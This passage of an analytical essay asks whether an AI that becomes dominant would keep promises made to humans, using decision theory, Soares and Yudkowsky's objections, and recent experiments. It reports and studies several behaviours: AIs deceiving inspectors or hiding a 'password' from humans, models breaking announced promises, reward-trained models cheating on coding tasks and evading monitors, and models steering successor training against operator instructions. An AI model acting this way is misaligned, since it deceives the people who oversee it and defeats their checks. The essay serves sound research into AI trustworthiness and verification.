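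MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, develops the objection against constrained maximisation. The reasoning that led an agent to acquire a disposition to cooperate also supports dropping it once the other side has cooperated. Gauthier therefore needs the disposition to be permanent. MacIntosh agrees that an agent could sensibly want a permanent disposition, because nobody would trust a disposition that the agent could drop. But he thinks such an agent has only "rationally causally configured" itself "to behave irrationally".

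MacIntosh thinks the disposition could be either of two things. It could be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes the agent cooperate against its own preferences. Or it could be a new preference for cooperating with others who share that preference, in which case cooperating is what the agent most wants to do. He favours the second reading.

A mechanism that made an AI keep an agreement would be part of its own mind, and once dominant, the AI would have a reason to remove it. A preference for keeping the agreement would be part of v in the keeping condition. Functional decision theory is meant to work without either. An agent that follows it keeps the agreement even with no such mechanism and with v at zero, because it treats refusing as the choice that would have left it unfree. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that the theory is reflectively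 stable in fair problems, meaning that an agent who followed it would not choose to replace it.

An agent that follows the theory has to work out what else would have been different if its decision procedure had given another answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has a satisfactory general method for this. The case of a perfect copy is easy, but it is much harder to say how far a committee's decision to free an AI, based on incomplete tests, depended on what a far more capable version of that AI would decide decades later.

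Humans need to know what this AI will do, not which theory is correct. The AI may not follow any of these theories exactly, but suppose it does reason as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend.

### How accurate the prediction has to be

In the running example, suppose humans free the AI only if they predict that it will keep its word, and they predict correctly with probability q. If they don't free it, the AI expects 5% of all resources. A policy of keeping the promise gives it

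0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.85q.

A policy of breaking it gives

0.05q + 1.00(1 − q) = 1 − 0.95q.

Keeping the promise is better if the accuracy, q, is above about 53%. At 99% accuracy, an AI that would keep its promise expects 89% of all resources, while one that would break it expects 6%.

The threshold rises with the size of the promise, from about 50.3% for a promise of 1% to about 68% for a promise of half. For the hitchhiker it is about 50.03%, because the fare is so small compared with the value of her life.

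These figures assume that humans are equally good at recognising keepers and breakers. More generally, let k be the chance that they free the AI if it would keep its promise, and r the chance that they free it if it would break it. Keeping is better if

0.85k > 0.95r.

| Chance of freedom for a keeper (k) | Chance of freedom for a breaker (r) | Keeping yields | Breaking yields |
|---|---|---|---|
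| 60% | 40% | 56% | 43% |
| 30% | 20% | 31% | 24% |
| 50% | 50% | 48% | 53% |
| 99% | 95% | 89% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

An AI has a reason to keep its promise if planning to break it would reduce its chance of being freed by enough. For a promise of 10%, the plan has to reduce that chance by more than about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Very cautious humans can therefore give an AI a reason to keep its word, even if they free few AIs of any kind. Humans who free nearly every AI don't give it that reason, even if they almost never turn away one that would keep its promise.

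### Predictions that depend on the wrong thing

A prediction can be accurate and still give the AI no reason to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world in which a lesion, not smoking, causes cancer and also makes people love smoking. Smokers there get cancer more often, but quitting wouldn't prevent it, because people's decisions don't affect whether they have the lesion. A follower of functional decision theory therefore smokes in that world, but pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem.

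Many tests of an AI could resemble the lesion. Suppose 80% of the AIs trained by a certain method keep their promises, and humans free every AI trained that way. Their prediction is right 80% of the time, far above the threshold of 53%. But they would have freed each of these AIs whatever it was going to decide. An AI gets 90% by keeping its promise and 100% by breaking it, so under the theory it should break the promise. The rate can stay at 80% only if these AIs have some other reason to keep their promises.

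Nate Soares, who helped to develop functional decision theory, argues that such theories don't make an AI generous. An AI that follows one cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. If a driver gives everyone a lift without judging whether they will pay, the traveller keeps her $1,000. An AI that wants paperclips would likewise give nothing to humans who released it without checking whether it would keep its side of the deal.

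Soares imagines humans who inspect an AI, don't really understand it, and guess there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe. They free it because a quarter of the universe on average sounds better than what they expect from the next AI. Many treacherous AIs would pass the same inspection. The AI can later see that the humans were guessing and conclude that they would have freed it even if it hadn't intended to share the universe.

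The same problem affects an earlier calculation in the running example. Humans whose prospects without a deal were only 1% would gain by accepting if they thought the AI more than 10% likely to pay. Suppose they start at 50% and have a test that is right 60% of the time. If the AI fails the test, their estimate drops to 40%, still well above 10%. They free it anyway, so the test gives it no reason to keep its promise. Starting from 50%, they would need a test more than 90% accurate for a bad result to change their decision.

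A weak test is more useful to humans who have better prospects without a deal. If they expected 5% without one, they would free the AI only if they thought it more than 50% likely to keep its word. They would then refuse an AI that failed the 60% test, so an AI that knew this would do better by being one that keeps its word.

### Why humans may be unable to tell

*If Anyone Builds It*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that even if an AI could bind itself sincerely, humans couldn't tell its commitment from a lie, a delusion or an honest mistake. They would have to work out not only whether the young AI believed its promise, but also what superintelligence it would become and how that superintelligence would decide.

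Yudkowsky and Soares compare the humans to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The salesman knows whether the car works and asks for $8,000. If the buyer can't tell, the possibility that the car is broken keeps even honest salesmen from making the sale.

A buyer who thought the car more than 80% likely to work might be tempted to buy it, but that estimate is for buyers in general. It doesn't apply to him if most of the salesmen are cleverer than he is and can tell that he knows nothing about cars, because they sell the working cars to mechanics and offer him the broken ones. Badly needing a car doesn't help him either.

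Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would probably be like a car salesman who is honest only with mechanics. It might keep its word to other superintelligences, because they could read its mind, but break its word to humans.

Updateless decision theory doesn't remove this problem. Even if an updateless AI chose its policy before it knew how well humans could read it, it could choose to keep its promise if it later found that they could tell whether it would, and to break it if it found that they couldn't. Humans who could tell would see that the AI was going to keep its word to them, and the others would respond the same way to any policy. So this conditional policy does at least as well as always keeping the promise, provided the AI can later find out which kind of humans it dealt with.

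### What FairBot shows

Agents that can read each other well enough can cooperate in this way. *If Anyone Builds It* describes programs from a 2014 paper by MIRI researchers. The programs play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so neither can punish the other later. Like the renegotiation programs described earlier, they can read each other's code first. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it.

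It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do. If each tried to run the other's code to see what it did, they could go round in circles for ever. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions this danger for programs that read and execute one another. FairBot avoids it by looking for a proof instead. The argument uses Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. It applies to two FairBots as follows:

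1. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of this statement existed, each FairBot would find it and cooperate, which would make the statement true.
3. The second step follows from the code, so the system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove the statement itself. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

The researchers proved that FairBots cooperate even if they aren't copies of each other and are written in different programming languages. Later work showed that programs that stop searching after a fixed limit can cooperate too, if the limit is high enough.

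FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, assuming its proofs are sound. But according to *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post about the work, it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could do better by defecting. The researchers also designed PrudentBot, which defects against some such programs but still cooperates with programs that can tell whether it will cooperate or defect.

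Humans who free an AI without being able to predict what it will do are like the program that always cooperates. An AI like FairBot would keep its side of the deal, but one like PrudentBot would not. Humans who followed FairBot's rule would refuse to free any AI until they had proved that it would keep its side. If they could never find a proof, they would make no deal, even with an AI that would have kept it.

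The result depends on strong assumptions about both sides. Each program can read the code that will actually decide the other's move and reason about it correctly, and each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. In the deal with an AI, humans move first, so the AI doesn't have to predict them, but it must be able to establish afterwards that they would have refused a deal with an AI that would break it. Humans have the harder task because they have to reason about a mind that may rewrite itself many times before it has to keep its promise, while the proof about FairBot concerns a program that stays the same.

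A player's announced intention is a much weaker guide to what it will do than its code. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks why anyone should expect another player to carry out a visible intention if that player would gain by ignoring it. Relying on a young AI's plan to pay has the same problem, even if others can read the plan, unless something in the AI ensures that it will still follow the plan once it is dominant.

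### Would partial insight be enough?

Humans might not need to predict an AI's behavior perfectly to benefit from an agreement with it. Suppose their predictions are correct in 30% of cases, but they can't tell which ones. They free every AI they expect to keep its promise to give them 10% of all resources. The AI can tell afterwards whether they had understood it, and keeps its promise only if they had. Humans then receive 10% of all resources in 30% of cases, or 3% on average. That is better than the 1% they would expect in a desperate situation, but worse than 5%.

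So partial insight has some value even when the AI finds out how much the humans had understood. Soares asks whether the humans would have decided differently about freeing a particular AI if that AI had been going to break its word. Average accuracy is the wrong measure of this, because humans can be good at telling friendly AIs from hostile ones in general and still have made the same decision about that AI either way.

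The 30% could also disappear if the AI has some control over its own mind. Soares imagines an AI that hides a "password" in a part of its mind that humans don't understand, and keeps agreements only with those who can find it. Another superintelligence would see the password and insist on being treated properly, while humans would see a mind that looked mostly cooperative. An honest AI would want to be easy to read, but Soares thinks a dishonest one has even more reason to appear that way. This reply therefore works best if humans examine the AI before it can shape what they find. Researchers can only partly read today's models, so they might not be able to do this in time.

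Humans could also ask for less. An AI might remain unsure whether they would have noticed that it was going to break its promise. Let z be the probability it gives to this. If it keeps a promise of 10%, it has 90%. If it breaks it, functional decision theory counts this as a probability z of having only 5% and a probability 1 − z of having everything. Keeping is better if

0.90 > 0.05z + (1 − z),

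that is, if z is above about 10.5%. For a promise of 1%, z has to be above only about 1.05%.

Soares doubts that even a tiny request would be safe. He takes a single star system to be about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so an AI would refuse to give one up only if it thought the chance that someone had seen through it was below roughly 10⁻²⁴. That is about the chance of 80 fair coin tosses all landing heads. Soares thinks a superintelligence could become that sure by studying the evidence humans left behind, including scans of their brains. His claim is hard to assess, because the chance of a mistake in the AI's own theory of what depended on what could easily be higher than 10⁻²⁴. A smaller request helps, but only if the AI keeps some doubt about what the humans understood.

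An AI that follows causal decision theory also has a reason to become trustworthy before humans inspect it. Changing itself into an AI that will pay would cause them to free it, which would raise its expected share from 5% to 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that causal decision theory recommends changes of this kind before a future dilemma. This weakens the objection that only an AI with an unusual theory of rationality would pay. But humans would still have to tell a real change from a fake one, and a successful fake would get the AI 100%.

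Another suggestion is to make the AI doubt that it has really won. Humans who had kept control in some other future might run simulations in which an AI seems to have become dominant, and reward the AI if it keeps its promises. Suppose keeping a promise would take 10% of the AI's resources if it had really won, but earn it a reward worth 1% of all resources if it was in a simulation, where breaking the promise would earn nothing. An AI with linear returns to resources would keep the promise only if it thought it was more than 91% likely to be in a simulation. An AI with steeply diminishing returns would keep it at a much lower probability. Soares expects that a superintelligence could tell whether it was in a simulation, because the real world contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could build.

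Soares's last objection is that humans who could verify an AI's promise wouldn't need the promise. They could keep a misaligned AI in storage until it produced a verifiable design for an AI that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans value, which would give them 99.9% instead of 10%. He adds that they would have to explain what they wanted done with their share in terms the AI couldn't misread, which is a large part of the alignment problem. The objection is more convincing against a promise to build a wonderful future than against a promise to leave a region of space alone. Checking that an AI will stay out of a region could be easier than checking that another AI has good values, although both require humans to predict a superintelligence's behavior.

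None of these replies works unless humans are willing to refuse to free the AI. Soares expects that in practice some bureaucratic process would release it because a competitor was close behind. Humans could try to prevent this by adopting a rule, well before any emergency, that they will not free an AI that fails the test. With the 60% test, such a rule would give the AI a reason to keep its word. But it would also turn away 40% of the AIs that would have paid, and humans facing disaster would have to follow it even though they believed an AI that failed the test was still 40% likely to save them.

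## Can a lasting disposition to keep terms be built and checked?

An AI with no other reason to keep a promise might still keep it because it values keeping its word (v in the keeping condition). Humans could try to train this value into the AI while they are still in control. The value would then have to last through everything that makes the AI dominant, including changes the AI makes to itself. Humans would also have to recognise it before they relied on it.

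### Values an AI would choose to keep

A goal or disposition is reflectively stable if an agent that could examine and rewrite itself would still choose to keep it. Many goals are stable because an agent judges a possible change to itself by the goals it has now. A father would refuse a pill that would stop him caring about his children, because he cares what would happen to them afterwards. An AI that values keeping its word has the same kind of reason to preserve that value, because without it the AI would break promises that it now wants to keep.

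An AI that keeps its word only as a means to something else has no lasting reason to keep it. Suppose it keeps promises because humans give more computing power to AIs with good records. Once it is dominant, it can take the computing power without needing a good record, so it can stop keeping promises without changing any of its goals.

It also matters what the AI values. Someone who keeps promises only because guilt is unpleasant would have a reason to take a pill that removed guilt, so that they could break promises without feeling bad. An AI with only an aversion to breaking its word could delete the aversion in the same way. An AI that cared only about its own conduct could build a successor that had promised nothing, give it all the resources, and let it keep them. The AI's values give humans lasting protection only if it cares that they get what it promised them, whoever controls the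 resources by then.

Even an AI that values keeping its word might not protect that value carefully. Suppose it has 100 points of resources, has promised humans 10% of them, and counts breaking its word as a loss of 12 points. By its own standards, it ends up with 90 points if it keeps the promise and 88 if it breaks it. Losing the value would lead it to break the promise, so it counts that loss as only 2 points. It would then accept an upgrade with a 20% chance of accidentally erasing the value if the benefits were worth more than 0.4 points. If it had promised only 1%, keeping the promise would leave it with 99 points, so it would count losing the value as 11 points, and the benefits would have to be worth more than 2.2. A smaller promise therefore also gives the AI more reason to protect the value that makes it keep its word.

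Small risks add up over many upgrades. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of erasing the value, the value has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 upgrades. A superintelligence might be very good at checking its own upgrades, but the first upgrades come when the AI is least able to check them.

### An AI that rewrites itself in order to be trusted

Causal decision theory gives an AI a reason to make itself trustworthy before an inspection, but not after the last inspection humans will rely on. Suppose humans scan the AI on Monday, the AI can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and humans decide on Wednesday whether to free it. If they will rely on Monday's scan, nothing the AI does on Tuesday can affect their decision, so it would lose 10 points by making itself keep the promise and gain nothing. If they will scan it again on Wednesday before deciding, rewriting itself to keep the promise could lead them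 to free it.

The AI would therefore turn itself into an agent that keeps its word only to people whose prediction came after the rewrite and because of it. It isn't enough for the prediction to come later. Humans who decide on Thursday by studying a copy they saved on Monday are predicting after the rewrite, but the rewrite has no effect on what they see, so the AI would leave itself free to cheat them. (An AI that followed functional decision theory would not draw this line by date.)

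The rewritten AI also can't keep reasoning about the promise as it did before. If it did, it would notice on the due date that the humans had already made their decision, and it would undo the change. The rewrite has to give the AI a goal it will still hold afterwards, such as keeping its promise to the people who checked it. To benefit from this, humans should tell the AI that an inspection is coming and give it the chance to change before they inspect it, because an inspection it doesn't know about gives it no reason to change.

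### When stronger optimisation overwhelms a trained habit

Today's language models do not decide by comparing payoffs alone. They learn from human writing to act in ways that people usually act, and developers then train them to follow rules such as honesty. The Luce choice rule, a formula for choices that are partly random, can represent these influences alongside the payoffs. One existing model of deals uses it to ask how human promises of payment would affect an AI that humans can still stop. The following is an adaptation of that model to a dominant AI's own promise. The probability that the AI keeps its promise is

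1 / (1 + e^−(Λ + βΔ)).

- Λ is the trained inclination to keep promises. If Λ is 4 and payoffs have no influence, the odds of keeping are about 55 to 1.
- Δ is the payoff advantage of keeping the promise, as a fraction of all resources. For a promise of 10%, it is −0.1.
- β is the optimisation pressure, or how strongly payoffs drive the AI's choices.

The sum Λ + βΔ is the logarithm of the odds that the AI keeps its promise. With Λ at 4 and Δ at −0.1, it changes as follows:

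| Optimisation pressure (β) | Λ + βΔ | Chance of keeping the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98% |
| 10 | 3 | 95% |
| 40 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | −6 | 0.2% |

The trained inclination to keep promises is equally strong in every row. The AI stops keeping its promise because it pursues its goals more effectively, and the inclination interferes with those goals.

More training of the same kind helps only a little. Doubling Λ to 8 raises the odds of keeping the promise to almost 3,000 to 1 when payoffs have no influence, but the chance still falls to 50% at β = 80. Cutting the promise from 10% to 1% helps more, because even with Λ left at 4, the chance stays above 50% until β reaches 400.

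The effect is much larger if keeping its word is one of the AI's goals. Its value then belongs in Δ instead of Λ. If that value is 12 points, Δ becomes −0.10 + 0.12 = 0.02, and more optimisation makes the AI more reliable. At β = 100, it keeps its promise 99.8% of the time. MacIntosh draws a similar distinction between a mechanism that makes an agent cooperate against its preferences and a preference for cooperating.

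Tests on a weak AI might not show whether it has only the habit of keeping its promise or also values keeping it. At β = 10, an AI with only the habit keeps its promise 95% of the time, and one that also has the value keeps it 98.5% of the time. At β = 100, they keep it 0.2% and 99.8% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the formula treats the inclination as fixed, although further training might strengthen or weaken it. But they illustrate how an AI could have an excellent record while weak and still be almost certain to break its promise later.

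### Whether current models keep promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six simple games. In one, the players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch too much. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its action in private. The models broke their own announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by doing so without harming the group, but only 38.4% of those to gain at the group's expense.

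The experiment shows that whatever respect the models have for a stated promise is often too weak to override an instruction to win, but it doesn't show that they place no value on promises. The researchers assigned the announcements, so the models were not going back on anything they had chosen to say. The researchers also told them to maximise their own payoff, and many honest people bluff when they play poker.

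In a second experiment, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in the Weakest Link game, where the reward depends on whoever makes the least effort. If everyone has announced the same effort, nobody gains by doing less. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where an agent gains if another makes a sacrifice, it broke its word 61.9% of the time. For Meta's Llama-4-Maverick, the rate ranged from 10.2% in one game to 98.6% in another. The same model can therefore look honest or dishonest depending on what it gains by cheating.

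Some models became more honest with experience. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of Claude agents all broke their word in the first round, but only 6% did in the second. When Claude played it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, however, the models became more honest without behaving any better. At first, both usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. Within a few rounds, they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, although neither was any better off. An AI can have a perfect record of keeping its word because it promises only what it would have done anyway.

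In longer games with free negotiation, models keep more of their agreements. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, built a conquest game in which four players negotiate in private and nothing enforces their deals. Humans kept 65.4% of their agreements across 82 games against AI opponents. A mix of six AI models, playing from the same starting positions, kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 77.7%, significantly more than the humans, but it also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations. When O'Neill and colleagues told the agents to deceive when necessary, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Training agents to win this game might therefore teach them to deceive.

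Models were less reliable in the board game Diplomacy. According to the preliminary analysis in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the average share of promises broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

Models also break promises without being tempted to. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tracked 525 promises to send money or goods in a simulated market. The agents kept 31.5% of the promises they made in ordinary emails and 56.9% of those in emails that the researchers classed as misaligned. If bad intentions were the main reason for breaking promises, we would expect the opposite. Agents may forget, or they may promise something they cannot do, which is the subject of *Empty Commitments* (2026). More capable models should make fewer of these mistakes, so their records will improve even if they care no more about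 keeping their word.

None of these games gives one player lasting power over the others partway through. A closer test would have a model make a promise while its partner can still punish it, then remove the partner's ability to punish and truthfully tell the model about the change. The model's instructions would not include winning as a goal. If the model kept its promises as often as before, something other than the threat of punishment would have to explain its behavior. If it kept them only until the threat ended, its earlier record would not show what it would do once dominant.

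### Whether trained values survive more training

Developers publish descriptions of the character they want their models to have, often called constitutions or model specifications. OpenAI's researchers have also published a method for training some of these traits. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses fifteen traits, which cover honesty, expressing uncertainty, staying open to redirection and protecting human agency.

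An AI can be honest in this sense without keeping its promises. If it says "I intend to give you a tenth" and means it at the time, it is being honest, even if it later changes its mind, announces this truthfully and keeps everything. Openness to redirection is not a substitute for promise-keeping either, because it depends on humans being there to redirect the AI. It could even work against a promise, since a careless or hostile developer could train promise-keeping out of a model that accepts correction. But making the disposition impossible to remove would also be dangerous, because the first attempt to instill it might have gone wrong.

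Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) with conversations in which it was rewarded for showing the fifteen traits. The resulting model did better than a comparison model on 44 of 53 independent tests of good behaviour and significantly worse on three. Its average advantage across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The researchers then trained both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The model trained on the traits kept more of its good behaviour, though the researchers say further work is needed to isolate the reasons.

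Training is more likely to override a model's principles when it directly rewards breaking them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model to follow a constitution that forbade gaming tests and helping with serious harm, then rewarded it for breaking those rules. Halfway through one experiment, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of the test requests, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reward training. By the end, the rates were about the same. In a second experiment, the models learned to cheat on coding tasks despite the rule against it. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference.

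The constitution-trained models also learned to argue that their rules did not apply. They did this in their reasoning for 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. For an agreement with a dominant AI, this may be the most worrying result. An AI under pressure to use resources well might break its promise without ever deciding to, by concluding that humans no longer count as the people it made the promise to, or that their tenth did not include anything valuable.

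Even training that has nothing to do with a model's values can weaken them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) took models that had already been trained to hold certain values and trained them further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The values weakened in every model, but remained strongest in those that had learned them from the start of training. Attempts to talk the models out of their rules succeeded 20–60% of the time, up from about 2%. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry training brought the rate back to about 2%. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model trained to have compassion for animals scored lower on compassion after training in general helpfulness than a model that had never had the compassion training. After training in coding, its score did not differ significantly from that of the model without compassion training. How much a value weakens therefore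 seems to depend partly on the subject of the later training.

The timing of the first training may also matter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared how much a trained behaviour eroded in two versions of a model after further harmless training. It eroded much less in the version that had been trained on documents about the model's principles at an earlier stage, though this result comes from a single run.

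So developers who want a model to keep its promises should probably start teaching it to do so early and keep mixing the old examples into later training. Humans can do this only while they control the training. After that, the AI would have to choose to continue, and it would do so only if it still valued keeping its word or had some other use for the habit.

### What models do when they can change themselves

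A few experiments let models revise themselves, within narrow limits. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model from the first version onwards, and remained stable through more than 100 changes. No model adopted values that favoured deception or manipulation, even when it was completely free to choose what to change.

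This fits the idea that agents preserve the values they already have, but it is a weak test. The models changed their instructions while the underlying network stayed the same, so their trained habits could have produced honest-sounding instructions every time. They also had nothing to gain by giving up honesty.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) added a measure of success. Coding agents started with different sets of values, and some could revise those values as they worked. The gap between the best and worst average scores was three times as large when the values were fixed as when agents could revise them. On a preliminary reading, the revised values had become longer and more specific to the task. The agents seem to have treated their values partly as tools for getting a better score. An AI that treated keeping promises as a tool would stop keeping them once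 doing so was no longer useful.

### Checking for the disposition

Watching what an AI does is informative only if an AI that would break its promise later behaves differently now. Suppose genuine promise-keepers pass a test 99% of the time, and AIs that are only biding their time pass it 98% of the time. If humans think an AI is 50% likely to be genuine before the test, a pass raises that to only about 50.3%. Repeating the test a thousand times doesn't help much if the AIs that are biding their time recognise it every time.

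Humans could learn more by varying the stakes. In the formula above, the log-odds of keeping a promise fall linearly with how much the AI gives up by keeping it. An AI that keeps its promise 95% of the time when doing so means giving up 0.1, and 88% of the time when it means giving up 0.2, has log-odds of about 3 and 2. This puts its optimisation pressure at 10 and its trained inclination at 4. Humans could repeat the test on more capable versions to see whether the line was getting steeper. They would still be extrapolating from stakes small enough to risk in a test to the whole future, and an AI that knew what they were measuring could choose its answers to get the result it wanted.

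A model's reasons for accepting or keeping a deal are also easy to misread. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let an older model, Claude 3 Opus, object to tasks it did not want to do. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, but the money may not have been the reason, because it changed Claude's behaviour no more than an offer to take its objections directly to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. Similarly, a model that keeps a promise might be protecting its reputation or following an instruction. Asking the model is not enough to establish its motive. When Transformer asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it replied that "even the AI you asked can't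 certify its own wants".

Reading a model's written reasoning sometimes works better. In the most dishonest groups in *When Agents Lie*, the agents' private plans revealed more than 90% of the broken promises in advance. But in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a judge model examined 20,428 broken promises and found that for most models, the reasoning usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. Constitution training can make this kind of check harder. After Khursheed and colleagues rewarded their models for cheating on coding tasks, monitors caught fewer of the cheats by the constitution-trained models than by the original model.

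Looking inside the network might avoid both problems. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) trained copies of a small model on 64 different sets of six values and used the model's internal representations of values to predict how well each copy would hold to its set. Copies whose values fit together well were more likely to keep them after the researchers inserted contrary text. The correlation was 0.43, which is useful for choosing what to train but far too weak to certify a particular AI. The test also used only a few misleading messages, which is much less pressure than an AI's values would come under as it became dominant.

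The most direct test would be to convince an AI that it has become dominant and see whether it keeps its side of a deal. But this would require deceiving the AI about the deal, and AIs that learned of such tests would have less reason to believe real offers. To limit this damage, Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes that a developer reserve special tags for statements it wants an AI to trust, filter the tags out of user input, and review every use of them each quarter. Ordinary experiments could still include invented situations if the AI understood the policy and could see that the tags were missing. The developer would make no false offers of cooperation to an AI that did not know about the policy.

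The draft allows a few exceptions and is meant to make human promises believable. It would also make one kind of test more informative. Humans could use the tags to tell an AI truthfully that a modest promise was real and that nobody would punish the AI for breaking it. They could not test a promise of a tenth of the universe this way, because the statement would be true only if the AI were dominant.

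### Whether the mature AI is a different person

When a chatbot makes a promise, it is already unclear who is making it. Transformer points out that the other party might be a single conversation, a persona, or the underlying model, and that a deal with one might not bind the rest. If a thousand copies of a model are running and one signs an agreement, the other 999 might deny having agreed to it.

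The problem grows over time. *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable humans. It calls this way of talking a mask that still has considerable control over what a weak AI does, but expects the mask to fail once the AI is superintelligent. In its view, the smarter version is in effect a different person, and even a sincere promise from the weaker one may not bind it.

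This argument combines a claim about identity with a claim about how trained values develop. The claim about identity is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Companies honour contracts signed by managers who have left, and new governments usually pay the debts of old ones, though courts and lenders give them reasons to that a dominant AI would not have. Some people also carry out a dead parent's promise when nobody could make them, because they care about the promise. A mature AI could do the same whether or not it regarded its younger self as the same person.

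Models also sometimes treat their successors as continuations of themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) studied versions of a model that had different ideas of what they were and could influence how a successor was trained. Versions whose idea of themselves allowed the successor to count as another self tried to make it their continuation about half the time, even though this went against the operator's instructions. When versions increased the share of one self-conception in the successor's training, they chose their own 74% to 99% of the time.

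The experiment shows that some models want to live on in their successors, and an AI that passes on its idea of itself might also pass on its promises. But the experiment does not show that the successors will feel bound by those promises. Similarly, a teenager may care about her future and still become an adult who ignores her plans. The models also disobeyed humans to continue themselves, which weakens the trust an agreement would depend on.

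The claim about trained values is harder to answer. *If Anyone Builds It* compares trained honour to people's taste for ice cream. Evolution gave people tastes that once helped them survive and reproduce, and people later invented ice cream, which satisfies those tastes but doesn't particularly help them do either. The book argues that an AI trained to keep deals would likewise end up wanting something strange that does not help the people it made deals with. For example, an AI that wanted as many kept promises as possible could create billions of copies of itself that made each other trivial promises and kept them. It might break its promise to humans if that freed up resources for more copies, because the total number of kept promises would still rise.

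People who expect human-like norms to carry over reply that AIs learn from human writing, in which breaking a promise wrongs the particular person it was made to. An AI that learned from millions of such examples might learn what promises are for, as well as the rule that they should be kept. There is some evidence that models learn broad traits instead of narrow habits. In one experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health.

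But harmful traits can spread too. Earlier research that Jagadeesh and colleagues built on found that models trained to write insecure code also gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in other areas. An AI that faithfully inherited human norms would also inherit their exceptions. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers, and that human honour has often failed when one side became much stronger. A dominant AI could learn from human history that people most readily break promises to the weak.

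Much of the disagreement is about how an AI develops from its young form into its mature one. If developers keep rewarding it for results, its trained commitment to keeping promises faces the kind of pressure that overcame the constitution in Khursheed and colleagues' experiments. If the AI directs its own development and already cares about its promises, it has a reason to protect that commitment at each step. The developers' training could easily come first, in which case the commitment would have to survive that training before the AI could protect it.

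Developers could begin to test this with the models they already have. One generation could promise something modest, such as a share of its successor's computing budget for a purpose that humans choose. The next generation would know about the promise, and know that it could ignore the promise without consequences. If each new model honoured its predecessor's promises even as models became more capable, the "different person" view would look weaker. If more capable models stopped honouring them, humans would find out while they could still decline a larger deal.
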